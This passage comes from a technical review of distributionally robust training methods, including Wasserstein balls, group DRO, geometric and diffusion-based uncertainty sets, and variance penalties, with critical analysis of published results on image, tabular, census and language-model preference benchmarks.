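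M-ADA's digit experiments more directly test the feature penalty, which keeps the search within a ball. Removing the penalty lowers mean accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing the push away from the source lowers it by 4.1. The theory describes this push as a minimum Wasserstein distance between inputs. But when Qiao and colleagues used squared pixel distance for the push instead of the autoencoder, mean accuracy was 55.7%, close to the 55.4% without any push. The benefit therefore depends on what the autoencoder has learned about the source, which the distance between distributions does not capture.

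The spread can also be reduced without a Wasserstein ball. JiGen, which trains a network to put shuffled image pieces back in order as well as to classify, reaches a mean of 53.1% and a standard deviation of 16.3 on the same digit collections. The standard deviation is 18.2 with ordinary training and 15.8 with the earlier Wasserstein augmentation.

Changing the pretrained model can matter far more than any of these components. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, ordinary training averages 63.9% over the five benchmarks with a ResNet-50, a standard network for images, and 72.2% with the larger ViT-B/16. This 8.3-point difference is more than ten times the gain from WERA. Their full method also compares each test image with stored class averages from the source domains to make predictions. That step adds 0.45 points on top of WERA, so the final score of 78.7% doesn't measure the effect of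 Wasserstein training alone.

Adaptation with labelled examples can have an even larger effect. In a separate experiment, Qiao and colleagues trained M-ADA on MNIST and then continued training on seven labelled house-number images from SVHN for each digit, which raised accuracy on SVHN from 36.6% to 56.3%. Comparing this model with an ordinary network without adaptation would mostly measure the effect of those 70 images.

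## Results on tabular data, population groups and preferences

Most of the image experiments tested changes in the inputs. In tables of survey or medical records, the relation between inputs and labels often changes too, because the tables leave out relevant variables. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares robust and ordinary methods on natural shifts of this kind, such as a move from one US state to another. The November 2024 version covers five datasets and 60,000 configurations (each is one method with one choice of settings). The August 2025 version covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of training and test distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations.

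Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and their performance depended strongly on the type of shift. Conditional shifts were the most common type. The model class and the hyperparameter selection method mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

This verdict covers robust methods as a group, so it does not isolate the effect of a Wasserstein ball. The first version, from 2023, tested no Wasserstein method. The software released with it, *WhyShift* from Tsinghua University and Columbia University, offers group DRO and two kinds of reweighting, so any figure for robust methods from that version describes the results of reweighting.

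A user who wants to train with a Wasserstein ball may have to give up tree ensembles, the model class that works best on tables. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, summarises an analysis of 10,000 robust models from the same project, in which tree ensembles had a far larger advantage than any choice of uncertainty set. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, which ask yes-or-no questions such as whether a person is over 40. Its prediction is constant between these thresholds and jumps at them, so the gradient with respect to the inputs is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for the ascent steps that search a Wasserstein ball. Liu and colleagues note in the paper on their Python library that whether a robust problem is tractable depends on the structure of the model and the loss.

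### Measuring conditional shift

To say that conditional shifts are the most common, one has to split a drop in performance into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the labels. Namkoong describes a method for this, which compares the two domains on the inputs they share. Let P be the source, Q the new domain, and S a distribution over inputs that are common in both. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at input x in each domain. Then

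$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The middle term measures the conditional shift, because it compares losses at the same inputs. The other two terms come from changes in the inputs. To estimate the terms, one trains a classifier to tell source records from new ones, then gives more weight to the records it cannot classify with confidence.

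For example, suppose that young people make up 80% of the source, 40% of the new domain and 60% of the shared distribution. The model's loss is 0.2 for the young and 0.4 for the old in the source, and 0.3 and 0.5 in the new domain. The average loss in the source is 0.24. It rises to 0.28 if we change the mix of ages to the shared one, to 0.38 if we then use the new domain's losses, and to 0.42 if we also use the new domain's mix of ages. Of the total increase of 0.18, 0.10 comes from conditional shift and 0.08 from the change in ages.

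In 80% of the 169 pairs where performance dropped significantly, the drop was mainly due to conditional shift. One of Namkoong's examples is a model trained to predict income in California and then used in Puerto Rico. The model had no information on language, which affects income differently in the two places. Adding language to the California data improved the predictions for Puerto Rico. A larger Wasserstein ball could not have done the same, because it can only perturb the columns in the table.

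The worst case used to train a robust method may also look nothing like a real state. Namkoong reports that, in predicting who has public health insurance, tree ensembles trained on the worst case in a KL ball did better in the worst of 50 target states but much worse overall. The min-max objective is designed to raise the minimum even if the average falls, but here that was a poor trade-off for most states. More generally, Namkoong calls distributionally robust training unreliable for worst-state performance.

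### Wasserstein training across US states

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, included Wasserstein DRO and four other robust methods. They used census data to predict whether people earn at least $50,000, whether they have moved house and whether they have public health insurance. Each of 51 states and territories served as the source for 50 targets, giving 2,550 source-target pairs per task and 7,650 in total.

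The paper's own method describes each person in a sentence, turns the sentence into numbers with a language model, and trains a small neural network on those numbers. The comparison counts only the pairs in which the best method led the second-best by more than 1%. The small network came first in 85% of these pairs for income, 78% for mobility and 45% for insurance. Wasserstein DRO and all the other methods that used the ordinary columns, including tree ensembles, together accounted for the remaining 15%, 22% and 55%.

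The share of first places is a crude measure, because a method that always came a close second would have a share of zero. The shares also do not show whether Wasserstein DRO beat ordinary training on the same columns, and they do not measure spread, since each pair has its own source and therefore its own model. However, they make it unlikely that the pooled results of the other benchmark hid a large and general advantage for Wasserstein DRO.

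### Group DRO

Performance can be uneven within a domain as well as between domains. Group DRO addresses this when the modeller knows which group each training record belongs to. If L_g(θ) is the model's average loss in group g, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights q_g are at least zero and add up to one. The two sides are equal because the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, training alternates between raising the weights of groups with high losses and updating the model on the reweighted data. The distribution within each group stays as it is in the sample.

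Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO fails when simply applied to a very large network. Such a network can fit every training record, so its training loss is close to zero in every group, including the one where it will do badly on new data. The highest group loss, which group DRO minimises, then gives almost no information about which group needs help, and the network needs stronger regularisation for group DRO to work.

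### A ball around every group

Konti and colleagues use an uncertainty set that combines group DRO with a Wasserstein ball around each group. They tested it on the Adult dataset, which covers 47,621 people and has 15 features, such as age, education and occupation. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They formed six groups by crossing race (White, Black or other) with the income label. The largest group, White people with low incomes, makes up 64% of the data, while Black people with high incomes make up about 1%.

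The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, and the test data kept the natural proportions. The training algorithm solves three nested problems, handling them in turn at each update.

1. Move every training point by 100 steps of gradient ascent, to increase its loss minus γ times the transport cost.
2. Average the penalised losses within each group. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of 0.1 times its average, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
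3. Take a descent step on the model's weights, using the moved points and the new group weights.

The second step can concentrate the weights quickly. If one group's loss stays 0.5 above another's, the ratio of their weights grows by about 5% per update, and by a factor of about 22,000 over the 200 updates in the experiment.

The table gives the results over ten trials, in percent. The average weights the six groups equally, and the range is the gap between the best and worst groups.

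| Measure | Ordinary training | Plain Wasserstein DRO | Group DRO | Ball around each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 54.7 ± 1.0 | 51.7 ± 0.4 | 69.5 ± 2.7 | 71.5 ± 1.1 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 8.2 ± 2.2 | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 56.1 ± 3.9 | 61.3 ± 6.1 |
| Range | 91.5 ± 2.4 | 97.1 ± 0.8 | 25.7 ± 7.9 | 19.3 ± 9.3 |

Plain Wasserstein DRO made accuracy less even and lowered the average. Konti and colleagues attribute this to the majority groups, which dominate a single ball around the pooled data. The groups are also split by income, which suggests a further reason. A model that calls everybody a low earner is right about all three low-income groups and wrong about all three high-income ones. Its average accuracy is 50%, its worst-group accuracy is 0% and its range is 100 points. The plain Wasserstein model comes very close to this. A constant prediction does not change with the inputs,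 so a robust penalty on sensitivity favours it.

The ordinary model is also close to a constant prediction, so it is a weak baseline. The groups differ by income label, so much of the range reflects the balance between mistaking high earners for low earners and the reverse. An ordinary model with a lower threshold for predicting high income would probably have a much smaller range. The experiment has no such baseline, so it cannot separate the benefit of group DRO from that of treating high and low earners equally.

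Most of the improvement comes from the groups. Group DRO alone cuts the range by 66 points, and adding the balls cuts it by another 6. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten trials, the last two methods differ by about 1.7 standard errors in range and about 2.3 in worst-group accuracy. This is some evidence that the balls help the worst group, but weak evidence that they reduce the range.

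The effect of γ raises a further doubt. For every γ tested, the method's average accuracy stays above 70%, its worst-group accuracy above 58% and its range below 22 points. Konti and colleagues present this stability as a practical advantage because γ doesn't need fine tuning. Plain Wasserstein DRO does badly at every γ. The table gives its results for γ = 9, which is not among the 11 values the paper lists, from 0.0001 to 8.

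But a stable result may also mean that γ does not control the size of the ball. Suppose the transport cost is the squared distance and the loss has a constant slope. At γ = 8, the best shift is a sixteenth of the slope. At γ = 0.0001 it would be 5,000 times the slope, but 100 steps of size 0.05 can cover only 5 times the slope, so the number of steps limits the shift rather than the penalty. The shifts at the two ends of the sweep still differ by a factor of 80. If the results change little across that range, the gain over group DRO may depend little on exactly which distributions the balls contain.

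A second experiment comes closer to testing several unseen domains. Konti and colleagues divided people into those with more and less education and built test sets with proportions from 90:10 to 10:90. On every test set, their method kept average accuracy above 70%, worst-group accuracy at 60% to 63% and the range between groups at 18 to 22 points. Ordinary training averaged about 55% on all the test sets, with a range of about 90 points. Its average accuracy was therefore also nearly the same in every domain, and the new method instead narrowed the large differences between groups within each domain.

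Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 56% on the natural test set but only 40% to 45% on the constructed mixes. Konti and colleagues take this as a sign that it performs poorly under larger shifts. This explanation is puzzling because the constructed mixes lie on both sides of the natural one and should include some that resemble it.

### Groups in a new state

An improvement for the worst group in one place may not carry over to another. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan to compare models tested in the state where they were trained with models tested in a different state. CVaR-DRO, one of the robust methods, limits how much weight each record can receive, so that training concentrates on the records with the highest losses. The accuracies are percentages,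 averaged over the three states or over three moves between states.

| Training | Same state: mean | Same state: worst group | New state: mean | New state: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9 | 63.7 | 77.2 | 62.6 |
| CVaR-DRO | 76.1 | 66.4 | 73.6 | 60.9 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 75.9 | 65.0 | 73.4 | 60.9 |
| KL-DRO | 76.7 | 65.0 | 74.8 | 61.2 |

Within a state, all three robust methods improve accuracy for the worst group and lower the mean by one or two points. In a new state, they do worse than ordinary training on both the worst group and the mean. CVaR-DRO still has a smaller gap between the two than ordinary training, 12.7 points against 14.5, but only because the mean falls further than the worst group does. All three methods reweight records instead of moving them, so the result is only indirect evidence about Wasserstein training. But it shows why a study like that of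 Konti and colleagues needs a test in another population before its smaller range can be taken as robustness to unseen domains.

### Preference training for language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, compared with a reference copy of the model. The margin m measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred response:

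$$m=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

The prompt is x, the preferred response is y⁺ and the rejected response is y⁻. π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities under the trained and the reference model, and β is a scale. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). A domain is now a source of such comparisons, such as a group of users with its own prompts and tastes. In 2025, Xu and colleagues proposed Wasserstein DPO, which trains against the worst-case distribution in a single ball around the whole distribution of preference data.

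*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) replaces the single ball with three separate sets, one for each type of shift: labels, prompts and the mix of groups.

The label set allows up to a share ρ of the preferences to be reversed. Reversing a preference changes its loss from log(1 + e^(−m)) to log(1 + e^m), which is an increase of exactly m. The worst-case loss for a pair is therefore

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\max(m,0).$$

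In ordinary DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss. With a finite label cost and an assumed error rate ρ between 0 and ½, the worst-case loss is lowest at a margin of m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.2 for ρ = 0.1. At that margin, the model gives a 90% probability that the preferred response is better, which is as certain as the assumed error rate allows.

For prompts, the method uses a Wasserstein ball over the model's numerical representations of the prompts, with half the squared distance as the transport cost. For groups, the transport cost is the same between any two different groups, so the Wasserstein distance reduces to total variation. Training moves the prompt representations, updates the group weights and then updates the model.

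The implementation takes only one ascent step on each prompt, starting from the original prompt, where the gradient of the squared distance is zero. The penalty parameter therefore has no effect on how the prompt is perturbed. The perturbation depends instead on the step size and a separate cap on the distance, so the experiment tests a small adversarial perturbation more than the worst case over a ball.

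Jian and Yang used short social-media texts that express emotions. The model completed the opening words of each text, and a scoring model rated eight completions for a mixture of fear and anger. The best and worst completions formed a preference pair. In training, fear counted for 80% of the score and anger for 20%. There were four shifted test sets:

- The six groups, which are clusters of similar texts, had equal shares instead of shares from 3% to 40%.
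- A synonym replaced at most one word in each prompt.
- The scoring criterion became 80% anger and 20% fear.
- All three changes applied at once.

The table summarises the published accuracies, which are the percentages of pairs that the model ranks correctly. The mean, the worst-group accuracy and the standard deviation cover the four shifted test sets. The last column is the difference between accuracy under the training criterion, with no other shift, and accuracy under the anger criterion.

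| Model | Training | Mean | Worst group | Standard deviation across shifts | Gap between criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DPO | 82.6 | 76.9 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| | Wasserstein DPO | 84.0 | 80.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| | Three-level method | 85.2 | 81.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | DPO | 87.6 | 83.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| | Wasserstein DPO | 86.8 | 81.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| | Three-level method | 88.7 | 83.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
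| Qwen2.5-3B | DPO | 76.1 | 74.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| | Three-level method | 80.0 | 77.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | DPO | 84.0 | 81.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| | Three-level method | 89.2 | 86.3 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The three-level method improves both the mean and the worst-group accuracy for all four models, but it does not reliably make the results more even. For all but the smallest model, the mean rises by more than the worst-group accuracy, so the gap between them widens. The gap between the two criteria shrinks for both Qwen models and grows for both LLaMA models. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, for example, both kinds of user benefit, but accuracy rises by 5.3 points under the training criterion compared with 4.6 under the anger criterion.

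The results for Wasserstein DPO are mixed. On the small Qwen model, it beats DPO on the shifted test sets and nearly closes the gap between the criteria, but mostly because it loses 2.0 points under the training criterion, while it gains 1.1 under the other. On the LLaMA model, it lowers the mean and the worst-group accuracy and widens the gap. The standard deviation across shifts rises on both models.

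These standard deviations are all small compared with the variation between runs. Each result is an average over three seeds, and the three-level method on the small Qwen model has standard deviations over seeds of 0.8 to 1.1 points on the shifted test sets. The shifts are also mild. A model that learned mostly from fear still ranks at least 74% of the pairs correctly when anger dominates, so the two criteria probably agree on most pairs. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what happens when groups of users want opposite things.

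On the small Qwen model, Jian and Yang also tested the parts of their method separately. The group weights alone raised the average worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 77.6%, and the prompt perturbation alone raised it to 81.0%. Unlike in the Adult experiment, perturbing the data helped much more than reweighting the groups. The groups here are clusters of similar texts, which ordinary DPO already handles fairly evenly, whereas the Adult groups required opposite answers.

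### The wrong ball or poor tuning

A defender of Wasserstein training can reply that many of these tests use a poorly chosen ball. A standard ball treats every column as equally likely to shift, although real shifts usually affect some columns far more than others. Namkoong argues more generally that modellers should build uncertainty sets from evidence about real shifts rather than choose them for mathematical convenience.

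One of Namkoong's case studies uses Wasserstein DRO to predict income, with people under 25 as the source and older people as the target. The ball perturbs only the columns that differ most between age groups. In related experiments with reweighting methods, performance varied a lot with the choice of columns. So the ball can matter, even though it mattered less than the model class across the whole benchmark. But the modeller has to know which columns will shift, and these studies used data on the target groups to find out. For a strictly unseen domain, that knowledge would have to come from other domains or from expertise.

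Poor tuning might also explain why Wasserstein DRO did not do better. Zeng and colleagues tried 17 configurations of it and between 138 and 200 of each of the other robust methods, so it had fewer chances to do well. In the preference training experiments, tuning may instead have favoured the three-level method, whose search ranges allow 640 combinations of settings. Jian and Yang gave the other methods comparable ranges where they could and otherwise used the defaults from the original papers.

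Tuning on target data can help a robust method. In the earlier regression example with a noisy sensor, source validation picked a radius of zero, although 0.6 was best for the new domain. Zeng and colleagues chose every method's settings with 32 labelled examples from the target state, and Wasserstein DRO still did not stand out. But with only 32 examples, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 7 points, which is more than the difference a better radius is likely to make. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large advantage hidden by poor tuning, but it could have missed a small one.

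Labelled target examples can also be more useful for training than for tuning alone. Zeng and colleagues compared using 64 examples for tuning with using 32 for tuning and 32 to train the small network further. Further training gave significantly better results for mobility and insurance. On the insurance task, training on 32 target examples improved performance by 1.2 points on average over all 2,550 pairs and by 5.4 points over the 500 worst. When such examples are available, training on them can therefore help the hardest domains most, without a Wasserstein ball.

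## Remedies when a plain ball leaves domains uneven

Liu and colleagues, in their work on data geometry, attribute the weak results of both Wasserstein and reweighting methods to the unrealistic distributions that a large set contains. They argue that if the set has to be huge to include the test distribution, the model's predictions become uncertain. The Adult experiment fits this account because plain Wasserstein DRO came close to giving everybody the same prediction.

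A ball may also include impossible images while leaving out a hospital with a different mix of patients. Reducing its radius will not fix both problems.

### Robust classification can return the ordinary classifier

Critics of robust training often cite a theorem from *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016). The theorem applies to uncertainty sets formed by reweighting the training distribution, such as KL and chi-squared balls. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error also has the lowest ordinary error, provided that the worst-case error is below 100%.

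The reason is that the worst case can only give more weight to the errors, and it treats all errors alike. For a chi-squared ball of size δ and a classifier with error rate e, the worst-case error rate is

$$e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)},$$

up to the point where it reaches 1. With δ = 0.25, error rates of 10% and 20% become 25% and 40%. The formula always rises with e, so robustness never changes which classifier comes out ahead.

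Classifiers are normally trained on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove that if the model can represent any function, the robust solution still makes the predictions that are best for the training distribution. They also show that, for a limited model with a single numerical output, robust training behaves like ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. This can move the decision boundary, but it makes the model more sensitive to outliers. In regression, by contrast, training and testing can use the same loss, so robustness in that loss is useful in itself.

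None of these theorems covers a Wasserstein ball. Hu and colleagues treat Wasserstein methods separately in their review of earlier work. Liu and colleagues still cite Hu and colleagues' paper in their introduction to support a complaint about both Wasserstein and reweighting sets, although they later say correctly that the theorem is about reweighting.

A small example shows that the theorem fails for Wasserstein balls. Suppose the inputs are points on a line. Class A has 45% of the data at −1 and 5% at 0.6, and class B has the other 50% at 1. A threshold at 0.8 makes no training errors, while a threshold at 0 misclassifies 5% of the data. Reweighting the data cannot add errors to a threshold that makes none, so 0.8 is the better threshold for every reweighting set.

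A shift within an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 with fixed labels can move half the data by 0.2, across the threshold at 0.8, so the worst-case error is 50%. With the threshold at 0, every correctly classified point is 1 away, so a shift can push only 10% of the data across and the worst-case error is 15%. Wasserstein training therefore selects the threshold at 0, even though it makes more training errors.

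### Sets that follow the geometry of the data

To remove unrealistic points, Liu and colleagues let probability move only between similar training examples. Their algorithm has three steps.

1. Link each training point to its k nearest neighbours.
2. Starting from equal weights, move weight along each link towards the point with the higher loss. The flow is proportional to the difference in loss and to the weight at the point it leaves.
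3. Take a descent step on the model with the new weights, and repeat from step 2.

The number of flow steps replaces the radius. A small entropy term keeps the weight from concentrating on a few points. An isolated, mislabeled point gains weight slowly because it has few links.

Despite its name, this "geometric Wasserstein" set contains only reweighted versions of the training sample. The theorem of Hu and colleagues does not apply to it because it does not treat all errors alike. An error surrounded by correct predictions gains weight from its neighbours, but no weight flows between neighbouring errors because their losses are equal.

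In a simulated regression problem, a misleading feature rose with the label in 95% of the 10,000 training points and fell as the label rose in the other 5%. In all six unseen domains, the feature fell as the label rose, more strongly than in that 5%. The table gives root mean squared errors. For the last column, Liu and colleagues corrupted 20 of the training labels.

| Training | Majority of the source | Average of six unseen domains | The same, with 20 wrong labels |
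|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Plain Wasserstein DRO | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| KL-DRO | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Geometric set | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The geometric set almost removes the gap between the source and the unseen domains, but it raises the error for the majority. Plain Wasserstein training has practically no effect. Just 20 wrong labels remove most of the benefit of the two ordinary reweighting methods, while the geometric set keeps most of its benefit.

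A classification test used coloured digits, with a colour cue that held for 85% of the training images and reversed in the test domain. Test accuracy was 11.6% with ordinary training, 33.5% with plain Wasserstein DRO and 69.6% with the geometric set. On radar data with an easy and a hard class, the accuracy gap between them was 47 points with ordinary training, 31 with plain Wasserstein DRO and 22 with the geometric set. Liu and colleagues give no error bars for these results, saying that the variation was small.

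These tests all suit the method, because the training data already contain some examples of the kind that dominates the new domain. If the source has only white digits on black, no link leads to a coloured house number. The links can also be wrong. When Liu and colleagues raised k from 5 to 100 in the regression problem, some links joined the majority to the minority, and the average error in the unseen domains rose from 0.49 to 0.67.

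### Sets built with a diffusion model

A generative model can propose new points that still look like data. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. Let ψ stand for its parameters, P_ψ for the distribution of its samples, and J(ψ) for a loss that measures how badly it removes noise from the training data. The robust problem is

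$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\psi:\,J(\psi)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_\psi}\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big].$$

The set contains the distributions that a diffusion model can generate while remaining reasonably good at its original task. The algorithm searches this set by adjusting ψ to increase the prediction loss minus a weight times J. It raises the weight when J exceeds the limit ε and lowers it otherwise. It then generates a dataset, trains the predictor on it, and repeats.

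Wen and Yang prove that the budget limits the KL divergence of the training distribution from the generated one, apart from some approximation terms. In this direction, the divergence can be finite even if the generated data include points unlike any in training. But the limit alone does not make those points realistic, since a mixture of 90% training data and 10% nonsense has a divergence of at most −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The points will be realistic only if the diffusion model tends to generate realistic data.

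The models forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, meaning the emissions per unit of power, after training on data from California for 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets covered California in 2021 and 2022, and Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom from 2021 to 2024. The table gives mean squared errors in thousandths. The standard deviations and ranges are calculated from the 14 published errors, using the population formula for the standard deviations.

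| Training | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.0 | 23.5 | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Plain Wasserstein DRO | 34.2 | 24.9 | 80.6 | 87.9 |
| KL-DRO | 28.8 | 22.2 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary, with generated data | 27.1 | 22.9 | 75.6 | 83.4 |
| Diffusion-based set | 16.3 | 13.6 | 46.2 | 50.9 |

Plain Wasserstein training lowered the error on every test set but slightly widened the spread, because the error fell least on the two hardest sets. Training with the diffusion-based set cut the mean error by almost two thirds, the worst error by nearly half and the standard deviation by about 40%. But it made the errors less even in relative terms, with the worst 10.8 times the best, compared with 5.2 times under ordinary training.

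The comparison with ordinary training on generated data is meant to isolate the effect of the worst-case search, but the ordinary model was trained on one generated dataset throughout, while the robust model was trained on 15 different ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the more varied data. Wen and Yang also chose the budget by average performance on validation sets, without saying which regions or years those sets came from. If those sets overlapped with the test regions, the test regions were not strictly unseen.

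The size of the budget matters for the same reason as the radius of a ball. The best value was 0.015. Smaller budgets kept the generated data too close to the training data, while larger ones trained the forecaster for irrelevant distributions and made it do worse on the real ones. Wasserstein distance from the training data was only a rough guide to difficulty. Errors were highest for Queensland in 2023 and 2024, at distances of 0.20 and 0.22, and lower for Queensland in 2021, at a distance of 0.31.

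### One ball for each class

Because some classes vary more between domains than others, a single radius may be too small for one class and so large for another that its worst-case examples resemble a different class. *Class-Conditioned Domain Generalization via Wasserstein Distributional Robust Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives each class its own ball, centred on the barycentre of that class's source distributions. Each ball's initial radius is the distance from the barycentre to the farthest source distribution.

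One test of the method was deciding whether to retire a battery, using charging data from four sources and one new domain, at six levels of difficulty. At the fourth level, Wasserstein balls with the full radii gave an accuracy of 40.2%, below the 47.6% of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the pooled sources and below chance for two classes. The balls were so large that the worst-case distributions of the two classes became hard to tell apart. Shrinking the radii until a statistical test could distinguish these distributions raised accuracy to 68.1%. Averaged over all six levels, accuracy was 49% for the nearest-neighbour classifier, 59% with the full radii and 70% with the smaller ones.

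But a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the best single source reached 88.4% at the fourth level, while one trained on the worst source reached only 10.8%. Accuracy that far below chance suggests the relation between inputs and labels in the worst source is almost reversed. Averaging such sources gives a poor centre, whatever the radius. The study also used only one new domain, so it provides no evidence about spread.

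The 2022 extension to more classes, WDRDG, keeps the largest radius but requires the worst-case distributions of any two classes to be at least δ apart. This requirement addresses a problem that occurred on VLCS, where the two radii added up to more than the distance between the barycentres for all ten pairs of classes.

However, the optimisation program that Wang and colleagues solve enforces a weaker condition. It requires only that some transport plan between the two classes has a cost of at least δ², whereas the Wasserstein distance depends on the lowest-cost plan. For example, two identical distributions, each with half its mass at 0 and half at 1, have a Wasserstein distance of zero. They satisfy the condition for δ = 1 because the plan that swaps the halves has a cost of 1.

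WDRDG also adapts to the new domain at test time. It computes the optimal transport plan from a batch of unlabelled test images to the barycentre samples, then classifies each image by the samples that receive its mass. The table below uses 15 training images per class from each source. Each cell gives the percentage without this step, then with it.

| Benchmark | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across domains | Worst domain |
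|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 42.4 → 48.7 | 11.2 → 2.7 | 25.1 → 46.2 |
| VLCS | 48.7 → 50.3 | 11.8 → 6.4 | 37.8 → 43.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 60.8 → 69.3 | 5.9 → 4.7 | 53.3 → 63.6 |

This greatly reduces the spread on PACS, mostly because accuracy on sketches nearly doubles. Accuracy falls slightly on photographs and cartoons, and on one of the VLCS collections it drops from 67.0% to 56.4%. The improvement comes from the adaptation step, which uses images from the new domain, rather than from the balls. The version without that step also uses only one nearest neighbour for each image, so part of the gain may come from averaging over several neighbours.

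The adaptation step assumes that all classes are about equally common. The transport plan must assign an equal share of the test images to every barycentre sample, so each of the seven PACS classes receives a seventh of them. The test sets fit this assumption because they had 20 images per class. If half the images in a new domain showed dogs, the plan would have to assign dog images making up at least 36% of the domain to samples of other classes.

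### Shifts within groups and between them

A single ball round pooled data copes badly when a rare group becomes common, and worse still if the group's own data also change. The hierarchical set of Jo and colleagues combines free group proportions with a ball around each group, larger for smaller groups. They tested it on datasets in which the smallest training group changes at test time:

- In the coloured digits, the images in the smallest group are turned by 90 degrees.
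- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds photographed on land are ducks and similar birds in training and seabirds in the test.
- In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the blond men have no glasses in training and all wear glasses in the test.

The accuracies below, in percent, are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group, hierarchical set | Average, group DRO | Average, hierarchical set |
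|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shifted | 65.9 | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Waterbirds, shifted | 91.7 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 94.6 |
| CelebA, shifted | 59.8 | 72.1 | 92.4 | 91.3 |

On the unshifted datasets, the hierarchical set improves the worst group by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. The balls therefore help mainly when the data within a group change, as intended. On CelebA the average falls by about a point, but that average weights groups by their size in the training data, and blond men make up less than 1% of the training images.

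Jo and colleagues also ran plain Wasserstein DRO on shifted Waterbirds and CelebA, with the same feature distance and a wide range of radii. Worst-group accuracy stayed well below the hierarchical method's 93.7% and 72.1% at every radius, which is good evidence that a badly chosen radius was not the main problem. But the plain method had no group information and used the hierarchical method's training settings, so the comparison measures the benefit of knowing the groups as well as the shape of the set.

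Their way of choosing the radius could be useful elsewhere because it simulates a shift within the source data, which ordinary validation does not do. They arrange the images of each group along a line so that similar ones lie close together, hold out the top or bottom fifth, and train on the rest. They then choose the radius that gives the smallest group the highest accuracy on the held-out images. In Waterbirds, the birds at one end of the line mostly had long beaks, and those at the other end mostly had short ones.

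The method needs a group label for every training image, so it cannot protect a group that nobody has identified. It also perturbs the network's features instead of the images, and some perturbed features may not correspond to any possible image, which would bring back the problem of unrealistic points. The results concern groups within a benchmark, so they do not show that accuracy becomes more even across hospitals or cameras.

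### Penalising differences between domains

If several source domains are available, the training objective can penalise unequal losses directly. Let R_e be the average loss in source domain e, and R̄ the mean over the m domains. V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds the variance of these losses (here with the mean loss instead of their sum, which only rescales β):

$$\bar R+\beta\,\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m\big(R_e-\bar R\big)^2 .$$

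Risk Variance Penalization uses the standard deviation instead:

$$\bar R+\lambda\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m\big(R_e-\bar R\big)^2}.$$

A quantile objective treats the sources as draws from a population of domains. It minimises the loss level t that a share α of domains would not exceed:

$$\min_\theta\ \min\big\{t:\ \Pr\nolimits_e\big(R_e(\theta)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

Suppose three source domains have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.4, their variance is 0.047 and their standard deviation is 0.216. The quantile in the table assumes normally distributed losses and uses the sample standard deviation of 0.265.

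| Objective | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | | 0.40 |
| Risk Variance Penalization | λ = 1 | 0.62 |
| Group DRO | | 0.70 |
| Quantile | α = 0.9 | 0.74 |
| V-REx | β = 10 | 0.87 |

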